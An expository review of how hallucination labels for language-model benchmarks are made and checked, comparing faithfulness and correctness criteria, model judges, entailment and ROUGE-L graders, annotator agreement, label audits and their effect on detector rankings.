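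Adding structure to the faithfulness prompt lowered agreement with the human labels (κ) by 0.104. The clearer prompt may have led GPT-5-mini to apply faithfulness more strictly, and so to flag more answers that contain true but unsupported claims. Agreement fell because the human labels measure something other than faithfulness.

The control changes the permitted evidence as well as the criterion, because both faithfulness prompts forbid outside knowledge and neither correctness prompt does. The two are hard to separate, since a judge cannot call an added detail false without using information beyond the reference. The control also used only one judge. With the same prompt (p2) and the same Llama-3-8B answers, GPT-5-mini's κ was 0.756 in the main experiment and 0.811 in this run, so a gap of a few hundredths between two prompts could be noise. The changes of 0.3 and 0.4 are well beyond that.

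### Removing the extra detail

If true additions cause the false positives, deleting those additions should remove many of them. Valjakka and colleagues took the 140 answers that both annotators had marked correct and had GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, shorten each one to its core answer by deleting text, without rewording or reordering anything. People who saw neither the reference nor the judge's label then checked whether each shortened version still gave the same answer. Two did not, which left 138 pairs of original and shortened answers. The average length fell from 48.4 words to 15.6.

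Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini flagged 73 of the original answers (52.9%) as hallucinated and 32 of the shortened answers (23.2%), a drop of 29.7 percentage points with a 95% interval of 21.0 to 38.4. The label changed from hallucinated to correct for 45 answers and from correct to hallucinated for four.

This is good evidence that added material causes a large share of the false positives. The cause of the remaining 32 is less clear. The people checking the cuts were told to ignore leftover elaboration, so some of the shortened answers may still have contained unsupported detail. Shorter answers are also easier to grade in general, and the experiment did not test answers shortened in some other way.

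Trimming every answer before grading would create a different error by hiding false details. "Melbourne, the capital of Tasmania" would become "Melbourne" and pass. The experiment could not measure how often this would happen, because all 138 answers were correct to begin with.

Some benchmarks judge only the core of an answer. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, has annotators label an answer "no hallucination" if its main content is right, even if a detail is wrong, and record the wrong passage separately. The answer about Tasmania is a hallucination under both of Valjakka and colleagues' formulas but not under this rule. *HalluScore* also defines "faithfulness" differently, as whether the answer keeps to the role and question in the prompt, so an answer that misreads the question counts as a faithfulness hallucination. Two benchmarks that both report "faithfulness" may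 therefore have counted different kinds of failure.

### An entailment model as a strict grader

Some graders have no prompt in which to state a criterion. A natural language inference model, for example, takes a premise and a hypothesis and estimates the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis. Valjakka and colleagues used such a model, with 11 billion parameters, and gave it the reference as the premise and the answer as the hypothesis. They counted the answer as hallucinated if the estimated probability was below 0.5.

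On the Llama-3-8B answers, the model labeled 133 of the 134 hallucinations and 155 of the 166 correct answers as hallucinated, which is 96% of all the answers. Its κ with the human was 0.053. Results on the other two sets were just as lopsided.

Part of the trouble is probably that a short reference contains little information without its question. The word "Melbourne" does not entail that the River Yarra flows through Melbourne, and it supports that claim only for someone who also knows the question. The formula for y_faith gives the plain correct answer a 0 only if R includes the question as context, and a grader that compares only the reference and the answer may fail even that answer.

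Lowering the threshold to 0.01, the best value for all three sets, raised κ on the Llama-3-8B answers to 0.380, with 62 false positives and 32 misses. No threshold could separate true additions from false ones when the reference covers neither, because the score depends only on how the answer relates to the reference.

Word overlap fails differently, more often by missing hallucinations than by flagging correct answers. With its cut-off tuned to match the human labels on the same answers, ROUGE-L missed 70 of the 134 hallucinations and wrongly flagged only 15 correct answers. A wrong answer can share most of its words with the reference, and the tuned cut-off was so low that even a little overlap was enough to pass.

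### Where the correctness prompt fails

Llama-3-8B, used as a judge, did worse with the correctness prompt on two of the three sets of answers. On Mistral-7B's answers, its false positives fell from 65 to 2, but the number of hallucinations it missed rose from 43 to 117 out of 153, and κ fell from 0.278 to 0.218. On its own answers, κ fell from 0.370 to 0.303. The change helped only on Gemma-2-9B's answers.

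This happened even though all seven judges, including Llama-3-8B, had passed a check of six simple cases, among them a correct answer with a true addition and a correct answer with a false one. A judge can evidently follow the rule on simple cases and still fail to apply it to the answers that models write, so a handful of test cases is not enough to validate a judge.

All seven judges agreed less with the main annotator as answers got longer. Under the correctness prompt, the three judges with the highest agreement differed from the main annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens. For complete answers at least 96 tokens long, the three judges' disagreement rose to 18–19%, and for answers cut off by the length limit it was 20–23%. GPT-5.4's κ was 0.79 on complete answers and 0.56 on truncated ones, and Claude's was 0.81 and 0.58.

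Both formulas help explain this, because one bad claim is enough to make an answer hallucinated, and every extra claim gives two labellers another chance to disagree. The kind of question matters too. TruthfulQA supplied 192 of the 258 truncated answers, and the two human annotators agreed least on its questions about misconceptions. The study doesn't separate the effect of length from that of the questions.

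### How much weight the human labels can bear

All of these error counts treat the main annotator's labels as correct, so in the two annotators' 29 unsettled disagreements, a judge that sided with the second annotator counted as wrong. The κ between the annotators was 0.808 (95% interval 0.729 to 0.879). By dataset, it was 0.832 on HotpotQA, 0.796 on TriviaQA and 0.690 on TruthfulQA, with wide intervals around each.

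Valjakka and colleagues report that automated graders agreed with the main annotator substantially less than the second annotator did. This is true of most graders, but for the best judges the gap depends on the answers. On complete answers, the second annotator's κ with the main annotator was 0.83, barely above GPT-5.4's 0.79 and Claude's 0.81. On truncated answers, it was 0.75, against 0.56 for GPT-5.4 and 0.58 for Claude. The human figures are rough because they come from only 213 complete and 87 truncated answers, but they suggest that a good judge with the right criterion can replace a second annotator more safely on short, complete answers than on long, truncated ones.

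The results are also limited to three small generators, which got 38–51% of the questions wrong, and to English questions with short references. A stronger model would presumably make fewer false claims, so false positives would make up a larger share of a grader's "hallucinated" labels. Suppose GPT-5.4's error rates on the Llama-3-8B answers carried over to a model that hallucinates on 10% of questions. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 would label about 70% of the answers "hallucinated", and six in seven of those labels would be wrong. With the correctness prompt, it would label about 20% "hallucinated", and slightly more than half of those labels would be wrong. In practice the error rates would change with the answers, so anyone grading a stronger model should measure them again.

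Valjakka and colleagues recommend checking any automated grader on a small human-labelled set before relying on it. They add that the annotators must apply the criterion the benchmark is meant to measure. Two annotators who both count unsupported details as hallucinations may agree almost perfectly, but their agreement does not show whether the labels track factual correctness.

### When unsupported is the right thing to count

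Faithfulness is a reasonable criterion for summaries of a document the user supplies. The user wants to know what the document contains, so an addition from elsewhere is a fault even if it is true. The criterion is a poor fit for questions whose stored answer is a single word, because nobody wrote that word to cover everything a good answer may say.

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu et al., 2024) applied this reasoning to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds relevant documents and passes them to a model to answer from. It collected nearly 18,000 responses from six models, covering question answering, news summaries and descriptions of businesses written from structured records. Annotators marked as hallucinated any information that the source did not contain, even if it might be true, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards when its record doesn't say so. The paper's reasons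 are that models often get detailed facts wrong, partly because what they learned in training goes out of date, and that such systems usually tell the model not to state facts the documents don't support.

Unsupported additions were much more common than contradictions, especially in question answering, so a grader that flagged only contradictions would have missed most of what the annotators marked.

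Even a faithfulness rule must specify how much a reader may infer from the source. The annotation guidelines in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), a benchmark for models that describe images, treat "This is a beach in Thailand" as a hallucination if the picture shows an ordinary tropical beach. They allow "This is a street in Paris" if the Eiffel Tower is in the background, although the image contains no statement of where it was taken. Niu and colleagues are stricter about text and have a category for responses that add inferred details or sentiments to the source. The formula for y_faith represents all of these choices with the symbol ⊨, so two benchmarks can share the formula and still disagree about what counts as enough evidence.

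An empty or evasive answer can avoid unsupported claims, so a grader that checks only for support could pass it. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), which tests long answers against supplied documents, therefore disqualifies responses that fail to address the user's request, even if everything in them is supported. The version in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) keeps the same prompts, which cover question answering, summarisation and rewriting for documents of up to 32,000 tokens, but changes the model judges. A difference between scores from the two versions could therefore come from the judges alone.

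Papers define factuality differently, so a reader has to find out what the annotators compared the text with to know whether a label means unsupported or false. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) follows Maynez and colleagues in defining faithfulness as consistency with the source and factuality as agreement with world knowledge. It also notes that Dong and colleagues took the source as the standard of fact, so "factual correctness" in their work means faithfulness.

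A benchmark can also let readers count either unsupported or false statements. Niu and colleagues put an extra mark, "implicit_true", on spans that the source doesn't support but that may be true. Counting every marked span measures lack of support, and leaving out the "implicit_true" spans gives an estimate of false statements. This estimate is only approximate, because the mark means that a span may be true, not that it has been confirmed. A similar mark covers empty fields. If a restaurant's record has nothing under Wi-Fi and the model writes that there is none, the annotators count a hallucination but record that the field was empty.

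FaithBench's "benign" class serves much the same purpose, but annotators agree less when it is included. People find it easier to agree that a sentence has no basis in a passage than to agree on whether a reader should mind. In the first release of the benchmark, Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected statistic similar to κ that allows for more than two annotators. Alpha was 0.748 for the clear-cut classes, "consistent" and "unwanted". It fell to 0.679 when they grouped benign summaries with the consistent ones, and to 0.58 when they also kept "questionable" as a separate class.

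Their example of a true but unfaithful statement shows another limit to converting between the criteria. If a passage says that water has a smell, Bao and colleagues count a summary that calls water odourless as a hallucination, even though it is true. Valjakka and colleagues' formula for factual correctness would give the summary the same label if the passage served as R, because the statement contradicts R. They built the formula for short reference answers that are presumably right. To measure truth when the source may be wrong, a benchmark would have to drop the contradiction clause and check each claim against outside evidence.

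## Checking labels against evidence, not only against the rubric

Benchmark papers often support their labels by reporting that two labellers agreed. Checking agreement catches most careless slips, because a second labeller is unlikely to repeat them, but it can't catch an error that both labellers make for the same reason. Suppose two labellers each miss 20% of the false claims, and neither marks a true claim as false. Both will miss the same 4% of the false claims if their errors are independent, but 20% if they miss exactly the same claims, in which case they also agree on every label.

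Labellers who share instructions, sources or gaps in knowledge will make the same errors. If the guidelines exclude checking citations, every annotator will accept an invented citation. If the stored answer to how many countries are in the European Union is still 28, the number before the United Kingdom left in 2020, everyone who trusts it will label the correct answer, 27, a hallucination. Two language models trained before a study came out may both label the study as nonexistent.

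When a paper reports that its labels were validated, it may mean any of these checks:

| Check | What the checker compares | Errors that can get through |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric check | the label and the written rule | gaps in the rule, and facts the checker doesn't know |
| Agreement check | labels from separate labellers | errors the labellers share |
| Evidence check | the claim and outside sources | errors in the sources, and claims no source covers |

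### Rating labels against a rubric

In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) relied on a rubric check of their test labels. They trained small detectors, called TokenHD, to find the wrong tokens in solutions to mathematics, science and programming problems. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and o3, supplied the test labels, which the paper calls ground truth. Human raters, who were given the annotation rubric, then scored a sample of the labelled solutions from 1 to 5 for accuracy (whether the marked passages contain errors) and completeness (whether the marks cover the major errors). The overall averages were 4.63 for mathematics and science and 4.55 for code.

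An error rate is hard to derive from these ratings, because an average of 4.6 doesn't show how many labels were wrong, and the description of the check doesn't give the number of raters or samples. The raters also saw the labels and used another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to help verify their judgments. They were deciding whether to accept proposed labels, which is easier than finding the errors from scratch. Completeness is the more doubtful of the two scores, because an error that GPT-5, o3, Gemini and the rater all missed would not lower it.

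The rubric itself has two rules that can conflict. Under one, a labeller who finds an error that causes a second error further down should mark both. Under a later rule for ambiguous steps, the labeller should mark the later step only if it adds an independent error. In a long solution, the choice of rule could affect the labels on many tokens.

Mathematics offers some outside evidence, because the correct final answer is known. In the test set, Min and colleagues counted a solution as free of hallucinations only if the labelling models had marked no errors and the final answer was right. A solution with a wrong final answer and no marked errors therefore belongs to neither of the two test groups. It is sensible to leave these solutions out, since their labels are plainly incomplete, but counting how many there were would have given a minimum for how often GPT-5 and o3 miss an error, which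 the ratings can't provide.

TokenHD's training labels came from four other models, and Min and colleagues argue that this separation prevents the detector from simply copying its test labellers, GPT-5 and o3. The separation helps, but two OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, carried about 90% of the weight in the training labels, and all the labelling models used the same prompts for a given type of task. Any mistakes the training labellers share with GPT-5 and o3 would raise the detector's score.

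### Errors that a rubric doesn't cover

A grader can apply a rubric correctly and still miss a dangerous error. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on three medical benchmarks that score answers against a list of criteria for each question. They had o3 answer the questions and a second model insert one error into a copy of each answer, such as a wrong dose or a missed warning about a drug. They then scored both versions using each benchmark's criteria and usual grader.

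| Benchmark | Original scored higher | Tie | Altered copy scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

The most common result on all three was a tie. The altered copy came out ahead much less often, and some of those cases are probably noise in the grading.

The ties occur because an inserted error can change the score only if it affects something the criteria cover. HealthBench Professional has about two criteria per question and HealthBench about eleven, which probably accounts for some of the gap between them. The type of error matters even more. On HealthBench, the original scored higher in 73% of pairs where the inserted error was advice to wait instead of seeking care, compared with 20% of pairs with a wrong dose and 16% of those with a wrong numerical threshold.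 Someone writing criteria can anticipate that an answer might fail to send a patient to hospital, but can't list every wrong number that a model might produce.

Wrong doses and thresholds were also among the errors clinicians took most seriously. Twelve clinicians reviewed 117 of the altered answers, with two clinicians per answer, and judged whether the error would change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. They judged that it would in 80.3% of reviews, and in every review of a dosage or threshold error.

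HealthBench scores measure answer quality and were not designed as hallucination labels. Converting them into labels with a cut-off will give many altered answers the same label as the originals.

### What agreement can and cannot establish

Some agreement figures are high because the labellers are barely independent. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had language models relabel 640 examples from datasets for judging whether a text is consistent with a supplied source. Google's PaLM 2, given four differently worded prompts, agreed with itself at a κ of 0.750. On the examples where the models disagreed with the original label, its κ was 0.696, while two human experts who labelled disputed examples reached 0.486 before discussing them. This does not show that the experts were worse labellers. PaLM 2 had the same knowledge and gaps under all four prompts,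 so its agreement measures how stable its answers are when the wording changes.

After discussion, the experts' κ rose to 0.851. They had settled most of their differences, but their judgments were no longer independent. A paper that reports only the later κ makes the task look easier than it was.

Low agreement is more informative, because when two labels for one item conflict, at least one must be wrong under any single rule. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people who marked errors in the same texts found similar numbers, 176 and 154, but often in different places. Their overlap, measured by F1, was 0.199 on the stricter of two measures and 0.340 on the looser one. *A bad way to measure hallucination* (Reiter, 2023) describes a protocol for counting errors by hand that gave results from about an eighth of the best available estimate to three times that estimate, although their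 average was close to it. An average can be reasonable even when the individual labels are very poor, as with GPT-5-nano's hallucination rate on the Llama-3-8B answers.

### Searching for errors that annotators missed

Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, looked for errors that several reviewers had missed. They collected chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases, and split them into sections at line breaks. Medical professionals, students training for medical professions and AI researchers then marked the sections they thought contained factual errors. At least two people reviewed 1,741 sections that contained claims, and they were unanimous on 1,339. They agreed that there was an error in only six of those 1,339.

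GPT-5, given the same answers, flagged many sections that the annotators had passed. Its precision against the unanimous labels was only 2%. Cecil and Freedman then sent 834 sections to new reviewers, mostly sections on which the annotators had disagreed with each other or with GPT-5. The reviewers were medical experts, who drew on their training, and fact-checkers, who had to find published evidence.

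| Labeller | Precision (experts) | Recall (experts) | Precision (fact-checkers) | Recall (fact-checkers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One first-pass annotator | 87% | 21% | 75% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 71% | 90% | 80% |

GPT-5's precision rose from 2% to 90% without any change to its output, because the new reviewers judged that most of its apparent false alarms were sections that did contain errors.

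The annotators' recall is low partly because the later reviewers used broader criteria. The annotators' guidelines excluded checking references and did not count missing information as an error in a section, but the reviewers often counted both. The reviewers also read comments from the annotators and GPT-5 before their final verdict, and a persuasive but wrong comment could have swayed them. Still, 35% of the reviewers' initial judgments, made before they read the comments, reported a major error, so comments and broader criteria can't account for all of the missed errors.

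GPT-5's recall is probably too high for another reason. If neither the annotators nor GPT-5 flagged a section, it usually kept its "correct" label without further review, so errors that everyone missed don't lower anyone's measured recall. GPT-5 had also helped choose which sections to review, so errors it found could enter the reference labels. New runs of GPT-5, and runs of Google's Gemini, had lower precision and recall because nobody had reviewed the new sections they flagged, but their recall was still far above a single annotator's.

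The new reviewers did not always agree either. Two experts reviewed 114 of the sections and disagreed on 22 (19%), while two fact-checkers reviewed 203 and disagreed on 66 (33%). Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.05 for the experts and, calculated from the counts, about 0.15 for the fact-checkers. Alpha is low partly because nearly everything in this pool was labelled an error, which makes chance agreement high, and the experts agreed on only two sections that there was no error.

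Cecil and Freedman found a similar pattern in MedExpert, an existing benchmark of chatbot answers to medical questions. They had medical experts review a set of sections where GPT-5's verdict differed from the benchmark's label. Of the sections that GPT-5 had flagged and the benchmark treated as correct, the experts judged 78% to contain an error. The experts saw only disputed sections, so this figure isn't the error rate for all of MedExpert's "correct" labels. They also took a broader view of errors than MedExpert, which is concerned with clinical harm. One disputed claim, about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis, seems unlikely to hurt anyone, unlike another about how much bleeding is normal afterwards.

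Reading an answer as a whole is a poor way to find such errors. When every section of a short answer was judged to contain an error, the first-pass annotators' most common overall rating was still "fully accurate". Making annotators deal with each statement may work better. On the Chinese part of Mu-SHROOM, annotators who rewrote answers to make them accurate identified more hallucinations than those who had marked spans, and agreed with each other more. Different people did the two tasks, so rewriting may not be the only cause.

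Searching can also be automated. Farrow and colleagues took 380 HealthBench pairs in which the original and the altered copy had received the same rubric score, and ran a simplified version of SAFE, a grader that Wei and colleagues published in 2024. SAFE splits an answer into claims, turns each claim into a search query and checks whether the results support it. The simplified version picked out the inserted error as a checkable claim in 88.7% of pairs and found it unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the inserted errors. But it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the originals, so these flags could be false alarms, real errors or a mixture, and the grader's precision remains unknown.

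### What happens to scores after correction

Nahum and colleagues measured how much corrected labels change a benchmark's results. They took 160 examples from each of four datasets in the TRUE collection, which cover summaries, dialogue, fact verification and paraphrases. Each label records whether a text is consistent with its source, so it can be checked against that source. The researchers had four language models relabel the examples, each with four prompts, and averaged the models' probabilities. Where the combined prediction differed from the original label, two of the paper's authors independently judged the example without seeing either label, then discussed their differences.

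Between 6.2% and 21.2% of the original labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. For example, one dataset wrongly labeled the statement "She is the nominee in 2016" as inconsistent with its source, which describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee that year.

The models' predictions were not reliable enough to replace the labels outright. They differed from the original label on about 182 examples, and the experts agreed with the predictions on about 84 of those, fewer than half. But when the models' combined confidence was above 95%, more than two-thirds of the original labels that differed from their predictions were wrong.

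Correcting the labels changed both the scores and the ranking of the nine models tested, four of which were:

| Model | AUROC, original labels | AUROC, corrected labels | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 3rd to 1st |
| DeBERTa, first trained on inference data | 0.93 | 0.91 | 1st to 2nd |
| PaLM 2 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 6th to 3rd |
| DeBERTa | 0.84 | 0.80 | 2nd to 8th |

The two DeBERTa models are small classifiers that the researchers had trained on other examples from the same datasets. Their scores fell when labelling errors were removed from the test, probably because the models had learned some of those errors in training.

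The large models' gains need more caution, because the procedure could not lower the accuracy of the combined prediction. An original label could change only if it disagreed with that prediction, and every change made the two agree. By these counts, the accuracy of the combined prediction, which drew on four models including GPT-4 and PaLM 2, rose from about 72% to 85%. The corrections may well be right, since the experts worked blind, but the procedure could not find cases where the models and the original label agreed on a wrong answer.

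The experts never saw about 458 examples because the label and the prediction matched. If 5% of those labels were wrong, the 23 additional errors would raise the datasets' overall error rate from 13% to 17% and lower the models' combined accuracy from 85% to 81%. The disputed examples don't show whether 5% is too high or too low.

### An audit procedure

The way to find shared errors is to review some of the items on which everyone agreed. An audit of hallucination labels could go as follows:

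1. Write down the criterion and the date at which claims should hold. Reviewers need to know whether they are looking for unsupported claims or false ones.
2. Draw a random sample from all the labelled items, whatever their labels and however well the graders agreed on them.
3. Have two people relabel the sample separately, in shuffled order, without seeing the existing label or any grader's explanation. Keep these first judgments even if the reviewers later change their minds.
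4. For each claim, record the evidence and the verdict, using sources beyond the one the original labeller had.
5. Let reviewers say that a claim is undecidable.
6. Review additional items on which graders or reviewers disagree, and have a third person settle what the reviewers can't.

The extra disagreements in the last step are worth the effort because they contain many errors, but they have to be kept apart from the random sample when estimating an error rate. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a benchmark has 10,000 labels, and that two graders agree on 8,000 items and disagree on 2,000. An auditor reviews 200 items at random from each group and finds 10 wrong labels among the agreed items and 80 among the disputed ones. The estimated number of wrong labels is

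8,000 × 10/200 + 2,000 × 80/200 = 400 + 800 = 1,200,

or 12% of the benchmark. Reviewing only the disputed group would miss the 400 errors in the other, a third of the total. Treating the 400 reviewed items as one random sample would give 90/400, or 22.5%, which is nearly twice the right figure.

The evidence record lets someone else repeat the check. For the question about the European Union, an entry might read:

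| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The European Union has 27 member states |
| Existing label | hallucinated |
| Evidence | the EU's own list of members |
| Date checked | 5 October 2026 |
| Verdict | supported |
| Cause of the wrong label | the stored answer, 28, is out of date |

The last field is easy to leave out, but it helps in deciding what to fix. An outdated answer affects the grading of every response to that question, including those from models not yet tested, while one annotator's mistake affects a single label.

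Undecidable claims need their own class because reviewers will otherwise assign them to another one. A prompt in *AutoData* (2026), a method for choosing training documents, instructs Gemini 3 Flash to list only the factual errors it is confident about and omit anything uncertain. This is reasonable for filtering documents, where the prompt treats false alarms as worse than missed errors. In a benchmark, the same rule would count every uncertain claim as correct. In *HotelCheckSpan*, a dataset of annotated summaries of hotel descriptions, Schmidtova, Dusek and Mahamood separate "Not Checkable" from "Incorrect" and "Misleading". A model judge may still underuse such a class. In *Real-World Summarization*, Google's Gemma 3 came closest to the human distribution of error types but used the non-checkable category too little.

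Auditors also miss errors, and planting known errors in the sample is one way to measure how often. Cecil and Freedman used a prompt designed to make chatbots introduce a factual error, and in 35 sections where they expected to find one, neither the annotators nor GPT-5 had marked anything. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, so the result is only a rough guide to what the audit missed.

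### Outdated and disputed facts

Even a thorough search can't always give a claim a permanent label, because facts change. The claim that the EU has 28 member states was true in 2019 and false in 2021. Its label could depend on the date of the question, the answer or the audit, and benchmarks rarely specify which. Two definitions covered earlier tie the label to a source that can go out of date. *HalluLens* uses the model's training data, and Valjakka and colleagues' formula for factual correctness uses the reference answer. The *AutoData* prompt's rule is to leave out statements that were once true unless they are clearly wrong today.

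Storing a date with each reference answer would solve most of this. An auditor could then correct outdated answers or add the date to the question ("How many member states did the European Union have in 2019?"). Rewording keeps the old labels usable, which matters if other papers have already reported results on them.

A model judge can also be out of date. When Farrow and colleagues added a criterion specifically for fabricated evidence, the grader caught 90.6% of the invented studies and statistics. But it also frequently flagged real evidence as fabricated, particularly studies published after its training data ended. A second model with a similar cut-off might well make the same mistake. The obvious remedy is to look the study up, which also gives the auditor a result to record.

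Disputed facts are harder to check because more evidence may not settle them. In Cecil and Freedman's study, experts and fact-checkers reached the same verdict on 73% of the sections that both groups reviewed. When they disagreed, experts saw an error more often than fact-checkers did. The experts may have used clinical knowledge that published sources don't spell out, or given more weight to the comments they were shown. The study doesn't separate these explanations, or distinguish differences of opinion from mistakes.

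Sometimes reviewers agree on the facts but disagree about what the label should mean. One of the altered answers in Farrow and colleagues' study attached an invented registry analysis to a correct statistic about hair transplants. Both reviewers accepted that the citation was fake. The doctor thought it could affect a patient's decision to consent, but the physiotherapist thought the patient already had enough information to decide. Reviewers of fabricated evidence gave matching verdicts on only 22% of pairs. They needed a rule about whether false support for a true claim counts, rather than more evidence.

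Benchmark builders often drop disputed items. When Cecil and Freedman calculated precision and recall, they left out sections on which reviewers in the same group disagreed, but most sections had only one reviewer from each group. If those sections were like the ones two experts reviewed, a second expert would have disagreed with the first on about one in five. In a separate analysis of whole answers, they kept disputed sections and gave each a fractional value, such as 0.33 if one of three reviewers found an error.

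Dropping disputed items can also inflate a detector's score. In the earlier five-answer example, relabelling answer B as hallucinated raised the detector's AUROC from 0.83 to 1. Excluding B because reviewers can't agree on it also gives 1, and if a paper didn't mention the exclusion, readers would see only the perfect score. Reporting the AUROC under both labels would show that it depends on B's label.

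## Rescoring a detector when text-overlap labels are replaced by a model judge

Changing one label altered the AUROC in the five-answer example, and a new grader can change thousands of labels at once. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) labelled the same answers twice, by word overlap with the reference and by a model judge. On one set of answers, a common detector's AUROC fell from 0.852 with the overlap labels to 0.584 with the judge's.

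### How ROUGE-L treats a long answer

The overlap labels came from ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.3. One question in the study asks for the year of *Pride and Prejudice*, and the reference answer is "1813". A model replied, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." Suppose that another model had replied "In 1813". ROUGE-L scores the two replies like this:

| Step | "In 1813" | The longer reply |
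|---|---|---|
| Words in the reply (n) | 2 | 12 |
| Words in the reference (m) | 1 | 1 |
| Words in the longest shared sequence (L) | 1 | 1 |
| Precision, L/n | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Recall, L/m | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harmonic mean, 2L/(n + m) | 0.67 | 0.15 |

Both replies give the right year, but the longer one scores below the cut-off and is labelled a hallucination because its extra words increase n without changing L or m. A reply that contains the whole reference scores above 0.3 only if it is less than about 5.7 times as long as the reference, so a 100-word reply would need a reference of at least 18 words. Janiak and colleagues found that Mistral's answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3, whether or not they were correct.

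A short wrong answer can pass a text-overlap check. A model that was asked how many episodes a television season had answered "23 episodes", while the reference was "24 episodes". The answers share one of their two words, so the score is 0.5.

Recall does not depend on the length of the reply, so it would give both *Pride and Prejudice* replies a 1. Santilli and colleagues found that recall, with a cut-off of 1, matched human judgments better than the harmonic mean did. But a model can raise its recall by listing several answers, since "1811, 1812 or 1813" also scores 1.

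### What happened to the detectors

Janiak and colleagues used 3,610 questions from NQ-Open, 3,842 from TriviaQA and 4,150 from SQuAD. The NQ-Open questions come from real Google searches, and the SQuAD questions were given without their passages. The researchers told Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to answer as briefly as possible. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, compared each answer with the reference and labelled it correct, incorrect or a refusal. Janiak and colleagues counted refusals as hallucinations, whereas CHORD counts them as correct.

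The study covers six detectors. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, on average. Length-normalised entropy measures uncertainty over ten sampled answers and adjusts for their length. Semantic entropy groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across those groups. EigenScore, LogDet and eRank measure how varied the model's internal activations are.

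The largest falls were on Mistral's answers to NQ-Open:

| Detector | AUROC, ROUGE-L | AUROC, judge | Fall in points | Fall as a share of the ROUGE-L value | Published fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 26.8 | 31.5% | 45.9% |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 24.7 | 26.7% | 36.4% |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 20.4 | 23.4% | 30.4% |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 | 12.0 | 19.1% | 23.6% |
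| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 10.7 | 12.8% | 14.7% |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 | 7.3 | 10.2% | 11.3% |

The "45.9%" in the paper's abstract is a relative change, calculated unusually by dividing Perplexity's fall by its lower, final score (0.268/0.584). Dividing by the starting score, as most readers would expect, gives 31.5%. Elsewhere in the paper the researchers do divide by the starting score, so eRank's average fall with Llama, from 0.765 to 0.638, appears as 20.2% in one place and 16.7% in another. Reporting the falls in points avoids this confusion. Guessing scores 0.5, so Perplexity lost about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing.

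Each model's results were less extreme when averaged over the three datasets. The last three rows use only the length of the answer, the mean length of the sampled answers, and the standard deviation of those sampled lengths.

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
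| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |
| Answer length | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |
| Mean sample length | 0.780 | 0.680 | 0.864 | 0.645 |
| Spread of sample lengths | 0.711 | 0.675 | 0.556 | 0.530 |

The fall was not universal. With Llama, three of the six detectors scored higher under the judge, two of them by only a point.

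When the judge replaced ROUGE-L, semantic entropy moved up to first place among the six detectors for both models. eRank fell from first to fourth with Llama, and EigenScore fell from first to second with Mistral. LogDet stayed last for both models.

For Mistral, AUROC under ROUGE-L and AUROC under the judge had a correlation of 0.55 across detectors and datasets. A detector that did well with one set of labels therefore tended to do well with the other, but with many exceptions. The correlation doesn't measure how far AUROC fell, since it would be 1 if every AUROC had dropped by exactly 20 points.

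Random errors by the judge could explain part of the drop, but not a change in the detectors' ranking. On Mistral's NQ-Open answers, the gap between Perplexity and semantic entropy was 1.6 points under ROUGE-L and 14.5 points in the opposite direction under the judge. Errors in at least one set of labels must have favored one detector over the other.

### Length as a shared cause

Length is the likely explanation. A detector might use the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each word is one token with a probability of 0.95, "In 1813" has a probability of 0.90 and the twelve-word reply has a probability of 0.54, so the detector rates the longer reply as more likely to be hallucinated. ROUGE-L also labels that reply hallucinated because of its length, so the detector gets credit for a correct prediction even though the reply is right.

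Santilli and colleagues held the detectors fixed and changed only the grader, using four question sets and four models of about seven billion parameters. Several detectors' scores rose or fell with answer length, and so did ROUGE-L. Token and character counts did well against the overlap labels but ranked last against the model judges' labels, as would be expected if ROUGE-L and the detectors shared a dependence on length.

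The detectors' scores in Janiak and colleagues' study also correlated with length. The correlations for EigenScore were 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral, and those for eRank were 0.76 and 0.80. Semantic entropy, which lost less performance than either under the model judge, had lower correlations of 0.44 and 0.63.

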